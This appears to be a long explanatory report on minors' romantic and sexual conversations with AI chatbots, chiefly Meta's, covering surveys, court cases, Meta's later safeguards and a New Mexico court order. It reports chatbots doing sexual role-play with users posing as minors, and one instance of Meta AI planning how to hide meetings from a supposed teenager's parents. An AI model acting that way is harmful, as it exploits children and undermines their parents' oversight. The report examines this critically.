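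That definition includes a teenager who talked to a fictional character once for ten minutes. When asked how they used or viewed the companions, 46% of the whole sample chose "tool or program", and a third chose at least one social use, such as practising conversation, emotional support or friendship.

Pew Research Center asked 1,458 Americans of the same ages narrower questions between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Its report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between these figures and 72%.

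Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% (about a third of all the children surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The difference from Pew's result may partly reflect growth in AI use in the six months between the surveys, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. A girl who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend has discussed a personal problem but might not call the answer emotional support. Only 5% of the AI users had such conversations daily.

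The largest survey is Gallup's, run online with Boston Children's Hospital and published in November 2026. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the sample as 15,925 people in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The respondents were 15 to 22 years old, so many were adults and the 33% is not a figure for minors alone.

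Children also start using chatbots before they reach Meta's minimum age. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on another Common Sense Media survey, this one of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 36% of the 9-year-olds. A 10-year-old with an ordinary Instagram account probably gave a false birthday when joining, and it may be one that registers the child as an adult.

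### Romantic and sexual use

Robb and Mann's survey provides the most direct measure of romantic use. In it, 8% of teenagers said they used AI companions "for romantic or flirtatious interactions". The survey took place in the weeks around the Journal's investigation, before most of Meta's later changes.

The figure covers every company's chatbots, and a single joke counts the same as a relationship lasting months. It doesn't show how many of the conversations became sexual. Some teenagers may have been too embarrassed to admit to romantic use, and others may not have counted conversations they began for another reason in which the chatbot started to flirt.

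A larger number has circulated widely. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,000 high-school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. If one student in a class of 30 has had such a relationship and the others all know about it, all 30 can truthfully say yes, so the result can't show how many students have had one.

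Researchers at Florida Atlantic University and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Teenagers most often said they used chatbots for entertainment, and some cited romantic companionship, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. Nearly half of the users reported at least one harmful experience, such as an uncomfortable request.

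Other surveys put the share with bad experiences lower. Robb and Mann found that 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, more than half of them only once or twice. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". None of these figures covers sexual content alone. The 2026 survey's question is the closest to what the Journal found, but a child could also answer yes because of violence, drugs or an insult.

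Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 minors aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. It found that 29% had turned to chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. That figure can mislead as a measure of harm, because a question about puberty counts, and a good answer to it may help the child. The survey also found that 27% had had an online sexual interaction that year, but this covers minors' experiences online in general, not conversations with chatbots.

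### How many of these minors used Meta's chatbots

According to Pew's December 2025 figures, 20% of American teenagers used Meta AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT and 23% for Gemini (summarised in Gallagher, 2025, *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*). When Common Sense Media asked AI users aged 9 to 17 which AI they used most often, only 2% named one from a social media company, a category that included Meta's AI, Grok and Snapchat's AI.

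These figures do not cover AI characters separately, and they can't be combined with the 8% to count teenagers who had romantic conversations with Meta AI. The share of all teenagers who use Meta AI and also use some chatbot for romance could be anywhere from almost zero to 8%. If the two habits were unrelated, it would be 8% of 20%, or 1.6%. But a teenager in this group might have romantic conversations with a character on Character.AI and use Meta AI only for other things. The calculation also leaves out teenagers who talked to Meta's AI characters without using Meta AI.

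A better survey would name each product and ask whether the conversation became romantic or sexual and, if so, who took it in that direction. It would also ask what age the account listed, since Meta's protections depend on that age.

### Individual cases

An individual case can show what happened to one person and in what order, but not how common the outcome is. It seldom establishes the cause, because other things were also happening in the person's life.

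Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Robb and Mann mention his emotional attachment to a companion when they call the dangers to young users "well documented", but the attachment alone does not establish why he died. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and contributed to his death. The companies contested her claims. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, finding those claims legally sufficient without deciding whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

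The other case involved an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", Meta's chatbot character. His family blamed the character's replies for the journey. The messages are strong evidence of why he set out, but Reuters' account is not a legal finding that Meta was responsible for his death.

His case shows that a chatbot can lead a vulnerable person to act on what it says outside the conversation. That matters for children too, since a Meta character suggested a real café to one of the Journal's reporters. His case does not show how sexual role-play affects a child.

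The main public evidence about Meta includes no identified case of a child harmed by sexual role-play with one of its chatbots. That evidence consists of the investigations by the Journal and Reuters, the later tests and the New Mexico judge's finding about sexualised use of the chatbots. Most of the published conversations came from adults posing as minors or using adult accounts.

Some harm may have gone unreported, because the conversations are private and a child may be ashamed of them. Of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot, 53% had not told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, and 33% had. A parent or doctor who notices a child's distress may also have no reason to ask about a chatbot.

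### Loneliness and AI friendship

Surveys include many more people than case reports, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results. Gault reports that people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern with AI use of any kind. Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never.

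Talking to AI may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking time they would have spent with friends. Or lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Something else, such as difficulty making friends, may also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. In both surveys, the researchers warned that their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

Chatbot use and loneliness can be linked even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers find it hard to make friends. Of those 200, 60% use a chatbot as a friend and 70% are lonely. Of the other 800, 20% use one and 30% are lonely. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. Overall, though, 132 of the 280 users (47%) are lonely, compared with 248 of the 720 non-users (34%). Users are lonelier only because a larger share of them have trouble making friends.

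The example is invented, but Common Sense Media found a similar difference. Among AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who did not find it hard at all. Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing people who have similar difficulties, but only for the difficulties they measured.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. That history may have begun before they first used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, said it was unclear whether AI use contributed to the distress or distressed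 students turned to AI.

*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research summary published by an app company, reports that in controlled experiments, a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Such experiments assign people at random to a chatbot or another activity, so the groups should differ on average only in that activity. The results are reasonable evidence of a brief benefit, but they can't show what happens after months of use.

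Moen describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Both findings could be consistent with the experiments if a chatbot comforts someone for an evening but gradually takes the place of other company. The researchers did not assign people to use chatbots, so an event such as losing a partner could have affected both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

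The results also concern adults, and loneliness is only one possible harm. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary research on young people suggested chatbot use and poorer mental health might also contribute to each other.

### The concern about one-sided attachments

Psychologists call an attachment to someone who cannot return it parasocial. Examples include a teenager's imagined romance with a pop star and a young child's attachment to an invisible friend. Such attachments are common, but AI experts inside and outside Meta told the Wall Street Journal that past research shows they can become toxic when too intense.

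A chatbot might make the attachment stronger because, unlike a pop star, it replies. Robb and Mann also note that AI companions tend to agree with users and validate them instead of challenging their thinking. A human partner has their own wishes and sometimes says no, so teenagers whose first experience of romance is with a chatbot that rarely refuses may learn less about dealing with another person's wishes.

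During sexual role-play, the Journal found, Meta AI planned how to hide meetings from a supposed teenager's parents. A real child could plausibly be harmed by learning from such a scene that secrecy with an adult is normal. But the Journal's tests could not show whether children learn this, or whether it changes how they respond to a real adult.

Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children's relationships with technology at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that studies had found children can form unhealthy bonds with technology such as smart speakers, particularly where love is involved. She thought it was too early to say much about how chatbots help or harm children's development, but she considered unlimited access risky at best and said that companion chatbots, if they had a place at all, should be used in moderation.

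### Whether the fears run ahead of the evidence

Some of the best evidence against the more alarming accounts comes from Common Sense Media, which wants to keep minors off AI companions altogether. Robb and Mann's report on the group's 2025 survey found that most teenagers approached companions pragmatically and did not treat them as substitutes for people. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent less. Two thirds of all the teenagers surveyed found the conversations less satisfying than those with friends. In the survey's announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the group's chief executive, James Steyer, nevertheless warned of a generation that was replacing human connection.

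In the same survey, 39% of companion users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion, most often starting a conversation. Gallup found that about 93% of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, happiness differed only modestly between children who used AI daily, who rated theirs at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and those who never used it, who rated theirs at 8.5.

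These findings are good evidence that chatbots have not replaced friendship for most teenagers. They are weaker evidence about a small group that may be at much greater risk, because an average over all teenagers can look reassuring even if a chatbot is harming some of the unhappiest. In the 2026 survey, 5% of children said they would go to a chatbot first to discuss feelings or personal problems. The share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, compared with 2% among the happiest children.

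A company does not need proof of lasting psychological harm before it stops a chatbot from acting out sexual scenes with a 13-year-old. Adults are expected not to do this with children, whether or not the child later develops symptoms. Evidence of harm matters more for harder decisions, such as whether to keep teenagers away from companion chatbots that do not flirt.

### The missing research

In April 2025 the Journal reported that rigorous studies of how young users relate to AI characters were probably at least a year away. By October 2026 such studies were only beginning to appear, and one of middle-school students by Maheux and her colleagues was nearing publication. Long-term studies of minors would need to measure loneliness and mental health before heavy use begins, and to distinguish romantic conversations from homework and ordinary chat.

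Markey asked Meta in 2023 whether it had researched the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. He asked again in a September 2025 letter, writing that Meta had ignored the question the first time.

Experiments can answer only part of the question of how these chatbots harm minors, because it would be unethical to assign children to sexual role-play. Researchers can instead study changes in access that they did not cause. Meta's pause in teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026 may be one they can use. Users who had just turned 18 kept access, while otherwise similar users a few months younger lost it. If the characters affected loneliness, the difference in loneliness between the two groups should have changed after the pause.

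The comparison would miss some of the effect if younger users moved to another company's chatbots or had accounts that listed an adult's age. It would also measure the effect of AI characters in general. To isolate the effect of romantic or sexual conversations, researchers would need Meta's records of users' chats with the characters before the pause.

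## What Meta changed after the reports

Between spring 2025 and November 2026, Meta gave teenagers a stricter version of Meta AI, removed their access to AI characters, and let parents see the topics their teenagers discussed with Meta AI. Most of these changes work only if Meta knows a user is under 18. Meta was slower to deal with minors on adult accounts and with adults who talked to characters presented as children.

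Before the reports, Meta had been moving toward looser AI safety limits. On 10 March 2025, almost seven weeks before the Journal published, Meta's head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, said at the SXSW festival that there had been an "overcorrection" in those limits. 404 Media quoted her as saying "It's not a free-for-all," but she said Meta wanted to allow more freedom of expression.

The table compares each change with the four situations from the Journal's tests. "On paper" means Meta's rules covered the situation, but no outside test has shown how well they worked.

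| Date | What Meta did | Where it acts | A: teen account, Meta AI | B: adult account, user says they are a minor | C: teen account, AI character | D: adult, character presented as a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Made a separate Meta AI for teen accounts | Account limits | Yes, but allowed kissing | No | No | No |
| By April 2025 | Limited explicit audio in celebrity voices | Not disclosed; probably instructions or filters | Voice only | Voice only | No | No |
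| By April 2025 | Left some underage characters calling themselves "ageless" | Character instructions | No | No | No | Weakly |
| By 29 April 2025 | Closed AI Studio to teen accounts | Account limits | No | No | Partly | No |
| August–September 2025 | Banned romance with minors and retrained its chatbots | Training | On paper | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| October 2025 | Adopted a film-rating standard for teenagers | Not disclosed; probably training and filters | On paper | Only if Meta suspects the user's age | On paper | No |
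| October 2025 | Promised parents a switch for AI characters | Account limits | No | No | Promised only | No |
| January 2026 | Announced the removal of AI characters for teenagers | Account limits and age assurance | No | Characters only, if Meta suspects the user's age | Yes | No |
| April and October 2026 | Showed parents their teenagers' topics | Account supervision | Indirectly | No | No | No |
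| July 2026 | Began alerts to parents | A classifier and human review | Self-harm only | No | No | No |
| July 2026 | Extended a stricter optional setting to Meta AI | Account limits | If a parent chooses it | No | No | No |
| August 2026 | Ended the creation and editing of AI characters | Character instructions | No | No | No | New characters only |
| November 2026 | Expanded age prediction on Instagram worldwide | Age assurance | No | Moves suspected teenagers to teen settings | No | No |

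### The first fixes, in spring 2025

Meta made its first changes after The Wall Street Journal shared its findings and before the article appeared. The most important was a separate version of Meta AI for teen accounts. Later reports differed on how strict this version was, but the Journal reported that the chatbot refused to go beyond kissing. Meta had stopped the sexual scenes but still permitted some romance for 13-year-olds, which was close to what its content standards then allowed.

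Because the service chose this version by registered age, it left out every minor whose account had an adult birthday.

Meta also sharply curbed explicit audio in the voices it had licensed from celebrities. This addressed the performers' complaint better than it protected children, because the limit, as the Journal described it, applied to the licensed voices and personas, and Meta AI could also reply in its default voice or by text.

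Some user-made characters that had presented themselves as minors began to call themselves "ageless", but the Journal found that they sometimes presented themselves as minors again later in the conversation. It did not report whether Meta or the characters' makers had changed the wording. A new label has little effect if the name, picture and back story still suggest a schoolchild, because the model uses all of the instructions when it writes a reply.

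By the morning of 29 April, three days after publication, teen accounts could no longer open AI Studio on Instagram, though adult accounts still could. 404 Media tried several accounts with birthdates that made the user under 18, and each got an error page.

This was not the same as removing characters. The Journal had described reaching user-made characters through both AI Studio and the apps' messaging features, but 404 Media tested only AI Studio. That may help explain how Common Sense Media's testers could still talk to characters from teen accounts that summer. Meta had also chosen to keep some characters available. In October 2025, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, the head of Meta's AI work, described a limited group that teenagers could use.

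### New training and a film-rating standard

In August 2025, after Reuters published parts of the content standards, Meta rewrote them and changed how it trained its chatbots to respond to teenagers. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta updated its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors.

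Training the chatbots was Meta's first fix that could protect a minor using an adult account. Limits on minors' accounts don't apply to such a user, but a model can be trained to stop a romantic scene when the user mentions being 14. The revised standards also barred the chatbots from playing a minor in a romantic scene, including when an adult asked for a schoolgirl character.

Meta announced a broader standard in October. It wanted its chatbots to avoid replies to teenagers that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie", according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*. PG-13 is an American film rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13.

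The comparison gives parents a familiar idea of how much violence or swearing to expect. It is less useful for romance, because a child in a role-play is one of the characters rather than a viewer. A kiss that is acceptable in a film for 13-year-olds could still be wrong for a chatbot to act out with one. Meta needed a separate rule for romantic role-play, and by July 2026 it had published one. Meta AI "is trained not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teens", according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

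The film industry also had a smaller role in the standard than the name suggested. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film rating system, Meta added a note to its announcement to say that the association had not helped write the settings, did not rate anything on Instagram and did not endorse Meta's approach. Meta now calls the default setting "13+". Unlike a ratings board, which judges finished films, Meta has to rely on software to judge replies that are generated only when a user asks for them.

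### The promised switch and the removal of characters

On 17 October 2025 Meta promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. Parents would also see the topics their teenagers discussed with characters and with Meta AI. The tools were due on Instagram in early 2026, first in English in four countries.

Safety staff had proposed a similar control in March 2024, which would have let parents turn generative AI off. The new plan was narrower because parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Parents could already limit a teenager's total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day, but that limit counted time with chatbots together with time messaging friends.

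Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters before the switch for controlling it arrived. On 23 January 2026 it announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access "in the coming weeks", until a new version was ready. The removal applied to anyone with a teenage birthday on their account, and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers.

This is the strongest of Meta's changes for a teenager on a correctly registered account, because it doesn't depend on a parent finding a setting or the model detecting a dangerous scene. It goes further than the rule Zuckerberg reportedly approved in late 2024, which barred teen accounts only from user-made characters.

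Meta's stated reason was that it was building better characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to those. This explains why Meta might not build the controls twice, but it doesn't fully explain why only teenagers lost the old characters in the meantime, unless Meta also considered those characters unsuitable for teenagers without the controls. Fine Day Radio, carrying an Associated Press report, noted that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harm to children. The timing suggests that the trial may have influenced Meta's decision, but it doesn't establish a motive, and other companies had also barred teenagers from chatbots.

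### What parents can see

In April 2026, Meta gave parents who supervise a teenager's account an "Insights" tab showing the general subjects the teenager had discussed with Meta AI in the past seven days. It was first available in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil. ChatAI's *Meta Adds AI Monitoring Tools to Teen Accounts for Parents* (2026) lists school, entertainment, travel, writing and health among the subjects. Gülen's *Meta's new parental dashboard tracks teen AI interaction themes* (2026) reports that parents can open some subjects to see narrower ones, such as fitness or mental health under health.

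On 5 October 2026 Meta extended the tool to its separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026) welcomed it in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* because it could prompt families to talk about AI. Parents see the subjects a teenager discusses "but not the conversations themselves", which leaves the teenager some privacy.

It also limits what a parent could learn about the problem the Journal found. Romance is not among the reported examples of subjects, and Meta has not explained how it would label a romantic role-play. "Writing" or "entertainment" would be accurate, but a parent who saw either label would not know the role-play was romantic.

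The alerts that Meta introduced on 16 July 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*) are more specific. A dedicated program flags conversations with Meta AI in which a teenager may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. A person reviews each one, and Meta then notifies the supervising parent and suggests ways to talk about it. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's meaning is unclear, because it considers missing a teenager in danger worse than alarming some parents unnecessarily.

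Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, had argued for the alerts. In a statement that Meta published, he wrote that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be at risk. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced a similar plan to notify parents when ChatGPT detected a teenager in "acute distress", according to AP News' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025).

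Meta's July alerts do not cover sexual role-play, so they do not fix the problem the Journal reported. There is a case for leaving it out, because an alert could expose a teenager who was asking about their sexuality, or reach the adult whose abuse the child was describing. A refusal by the chatbot protects the child without that risk.

In the same announcement, Meta extended Limited Content, a stricter setting that parents can choose on Instagram, to conversations with Meta AI. With the setting on, Meta AI declines a wider range of requests. All of these tools work only if a parent has turned on supervision and Meta treats the teenager's account as a teenager's.

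### How Meta estimates age, and how it can be wrong

So many protections depend on Meta's estimate of a user's age that the estimate now matters more than any single rule about what a chatbot may write. Meta's software predicts age from clues such as birthday posts, friends and login times. More recently, in some countries, it has also analysed physical characteristics in photos and videos.

Meta (2022) gave an early description of this technology, which it called an adult classifier. Such a classifier typically scores each account on how likely its user is to be under 18. The company then picks a cut-off and treats every account that scores above it as a teenager's.

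Wherever Meta sets the cut-off, it will misclassify some minors and some adults. A 15-year-old treated as an adult gets the adult version of Meta AI and can open AI characters, while a 30-year-old treated as a minor loses the characters and has to prove their age to get them back. Lowering the cut-off identifies more teenagers but also misclassifies more adults.

Suppose a million accounts have adult birthdays, but 50,000 of them belong to teenagers. The software catches 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. It moves 40,000 teenagers to teen settings, misses 10,000 and also moves 19,000 adults, so almost a third of the accounts it moves belong to adults. If Meta lowers the cut-off until the software catches 90% of the teenagers but flags 5% of the adults, it misses only 5,000 teenagers. It also moves 47,500 adults, more than the 45,000 teenagers it catches.

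The figures are invented because Meta has not published the real ones. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* found no accuracy figure, no rate for either kind of mistake and no breakdown by demographic group. Meta also had not disclosed how well the software works near the ages of 13, 16 and 18, where a small error changes which rules apply.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge the software. In the first example, it classifies 97% of the accounts correctly but misses one teenager in five. A program that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly, because only 5% of the accounts belong to teenagers.

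On 9 November 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI age detection on Instagram worldwide. Holt (2026) reports that Meta will also use it more on Facebook and Threads, in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*. The expansion should bring millions more teenagers under the protections, according to Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026). Even if Meta moves that many accounts, the total will not show how many belong to adults or how many teenagers the software misses.

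Ruchica S (2026) explains in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* that Instagram can also put an account into teen settings when its listed birthday is an adult's, and that parts of the process remained unclear for users in India. Instagram has accepted proof such as a video of the user's face, which may be a lot to share just to keep using an AI character.

The Center for Democracy and Technology objects to age checks on these grounds. Kate Ruane, who directs its work on free expression, approved of giving families more choice and control, but warned that Meta's settlement with the states would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" (Fortune, 2026). Her objection is strongest where a check decides who may speak or read and weaker where it decides only whether a chatbot will flirt, though the same age estimate controls both.

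Even a perfect estimate of the account holder's age would miss children who use an adult's account. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 54% of 8- to 12-year-olds on social media used a parent's or carer's account, according to eWeek. A nine-year-old using a mother's account gets the adult version of Meta AI, even if Meta has the mother's age right. The child's only remaining protection is how the chatbot responds to what the child writes.

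### The gaps that stayed open longest

A child using an adult account is in the same position as the Journal's testers who used adult accounts and said they were minors. Meta's spring 2025 fixes did almost nothing for these children. The first change aimed at the problem was the new training in August, four months later.

Age prediction can move some of these users to teen settings. But the clues Meta reportedly uses do not include what users tell a chatbot. A 14-year-old could tell Meta AI her age and still keep an adult account, if her posts and friends did not suggest that she was a minor. Using chats as evidence would fix this, but Meta would then be examining private conversations to decide what kind of account a person may have.

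Age assurance does not address adults who talk to characters presented as minors. In April 2025 Meta announced that people could no longer create characters under 18, but in August Reuters found one based on a 16-year-old actor. The revised standards then banned romantic role-play in which the chatbot played a minor. Adults could still create new characters until August 2026, including private ones that skipped the review before publication.

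### Whether the changes have worked

Outside testers have good evidence about the first fixes but very little about the later ones. The Journal's retest and Common Sense Media's August 2025 assessment both found improvement on teen accounts. But both came before Meta could have finished its new training, and before it introduced the film-rating standard and removed characters.

The main later tests covered other subjects, such as eating disorders and violence, so the public has mainly Meta's description of how it trains the chatbot to follow the ban on romance. That description is evidence of what Meta wants the chatbot to do, but not of how reliably the chatbot does it. An outside group could check the ban by repeating the Journal's tests on teen accounts and on adult accounts whose users say they are minors. If the chatbot refused on the teen accounts but flirted on the adult ones, the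 gap from April 2025 would still be open.

The removal of characters is easier to verify, because a tester with a teen account only has to check whether a character opens. It is also the change most likely to have worked for teenagers who registered with their real age, though they may have moved to another company's characters.

Parents' views of the changes are harder to find. Meta reports that it used feedback from parents in designing the 13+ setting and the alerts, but its announcements do not include survey results or the number of families using supervision. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the new tools reach most teenagers or a small minority with unusually attentive parents.

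### Where things stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, Meta had not announced a return of AI characters for teenagers, as far as its published statements show. Its post about the removal gives no date for the new version, and the parental tools Meta released in April and October cover Meta AI. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters are supposed to keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta had described the characters it previously offered teenagers in much the same way, so the main improvement may be the switch for parents.

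Teenagers can still use Meta AI. On teen accounts, it is meant to refuse sexual and romantic conversation by default. A supervising parent can choose the stricter setting, see the topics discussed that week and receive alerts about self-harm. In August 2026, the California Attorney General announced a proposed settlement that would require further protections for children if a court approves it.

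Meta has restricted adults less than minors. When the Journal published its investigation, adults could engage in romantic role-play with both Meta AI and AI characters, and Meta has not announced an end to this. Its revised standards forbid the chatbot to play a minor in such role-play, but an adult can still ask it to, and whether it refuses depends on its training and filters.

On 10 August 2026, four days after a New Mexico judge ordered restrictions on its chatbots, Meta stopped letting people create or edit AI characters. The change prevents people from making new characters that pose as children, in public or in private, but it does not by itself remove existing characters. Because their makers can no longer edit them, Meta has to find and remove any that still present themselves as minors.

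## What the courts ordered in New Mexico and in the settlement with the states

On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent minors in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Twenty days later Meta settled with most other states. New Mexico's attorney general says that settlement includes no such ban. The very large sums of money in both cases relate to the design of Facebook and Instagram and what Meta told the public about them, not to its chatbots.

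### The jury's verdict in New Mexico

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, less than three months after Meta AI launched. The state alleged that Meta made false public statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children, according to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026). The complaint was about Meta's social media platforms, and chatbots became part of the evidence only later.

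The court divided the case into two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform but would not have done so if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. They settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

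Each "violation" in this verdict therefore represents a young user rather than a false statement or a harmful conversation. For comparison, Meta's data showed that about 180,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. Jurors heard some testimony about chatbots, but the verdict did not assign any of the $375 million to chatbots.

### The public nuisance ruling

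Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury from 4 to 22 May. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Water pollution, for example, is a public nuisance if it kills fish that anyone may catch, but not if it only deprives fifty landowners of water for their own land. A court that finds a public nuisance can order whoever caused it to stop the harm and pay for repairing it.

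Meta argued for limits on the court's power by comparing itself to a polluting factory. It said a judge may order the factory to stop its emissions and fix the existing harm, but may not close it or make its owner treat illnesses the factory didn't cause. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but ruled for the state. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertising as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

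Meta also argued that its services are private, that many other things affect teenagers' mental health, and that studies have not definitively shown that social media is a cause. The judge answered that the effects had spread to public schools, hospitals and police, and that Meta could be liable for contributing substantially even if it was not the only cause. He thought Meta's experts had applied too strict a test for causation, and he preferred the witnesses who weighed all the evidence together.

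New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*), but Biedscheid ordered $567 million. He cut the state's 15-year plan to five years, allowed for other companies' share of the harm and rejected funding for new clinics. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for education, referrals and running the programme. The award is based on the cost of these services, and none of it is set aside for harm from chatbots. The jury's penalty brings the total to $942 million.

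### The chatbot terms

The First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from engaging in romantic or sexualised interactions with chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with anyone under 18.

The first duty clearly covers a teen account talking to Meta AI. It bans romance as well as sex, so the version of Meta AI from spring 2025 that reportedly allowed kissing would have violated it. The duty also covers a teen account talking to an AI character. The order refers to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" and makes no exception for characters that members of the public designed. Meta's model writes those characters' replies too, so there is little reason to infer an exception.

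Together, the two duties cover a user on an adult account who claims to be a minor. If the user really is 14, the first duty applies, because the order refers to users under 18, whatever age the account lists. If the user is an adult pretending to be 14, as the Journal's reporters were, the scene simulates a romance with a minor and the second duty applies. Meta has to stop the conversation in either case, so it doesn't need to determine whether the user is telling the truth.

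The second duty also covers an adult talking to a character presented as a schoolchild, the situation Meta had been slowest to address. The order bans simulating the interaction, which doesn't require a real child, so the duty applies even if Meta objects that an invented eighth-grader is not a "person" under 18.

The word "discusses" may be too broad. Read literally, it would stop an adult who was abused as a child from talking about it with Meta AI, or a parent from asking about a 15-year-old's first boyfriend. Meta's revised guidelines allow factual discussion of such subjects. A court would probably read the order as allowing it too, but the text contains no such exception.

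Read strictly, the word "prevent" means that Meta would break the order if a chatbot sent one romantic reply to one teenager. The order sets no acceptable failure rate for chatbots and no method of testing them. It is more precise about images of child sexual abuse, where Meta must report how well it detects new ones each year and improve its rate by at least 5% over the five years.

The judge also refused the state's request for an independent monitor because he found the state's proposed standards too vague. Instead, Meta must report to the court and the state by 30 June and 31 December each year, and the state can ask for penalties if it believes Meta has not complied. State officials could check compliance with the chatbot terms by repeating the Journal's tests on accounts in New Mexico.

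Enforcement will depend heavily on how well Meta identifies minors. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal law on children's privacy prevented him from making Meta collect children's personal data to check their ages. He adopted measures Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as a minor until they prove otherwise. Meta must also search profiles, images, posts and comments for users who admit to an age different from the one they gave. That list doesn't include chatbot conversations, where some of the Journal's testers gave their ages.

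The order doesn't apply to WhatsApp, one of the apps that include Meta AI. The judge left it out mainly because WhatsApp does not recommend people or content to teenagers. That reason makes sense for the danger from adult strangers, but it has little bearing on a chatbot, which can flirt with a child on WhatsApp as easily as on Instagram.

Meta's own guidelines had banned most of this conduct since September 2025. Meta can loosen those guidelines whenever it likes, as it has done before, but while the order is in force, it needs the state's written agreement or the court's permission to weaken the order's protections.

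### Meta's surprise at how people used the chatbots

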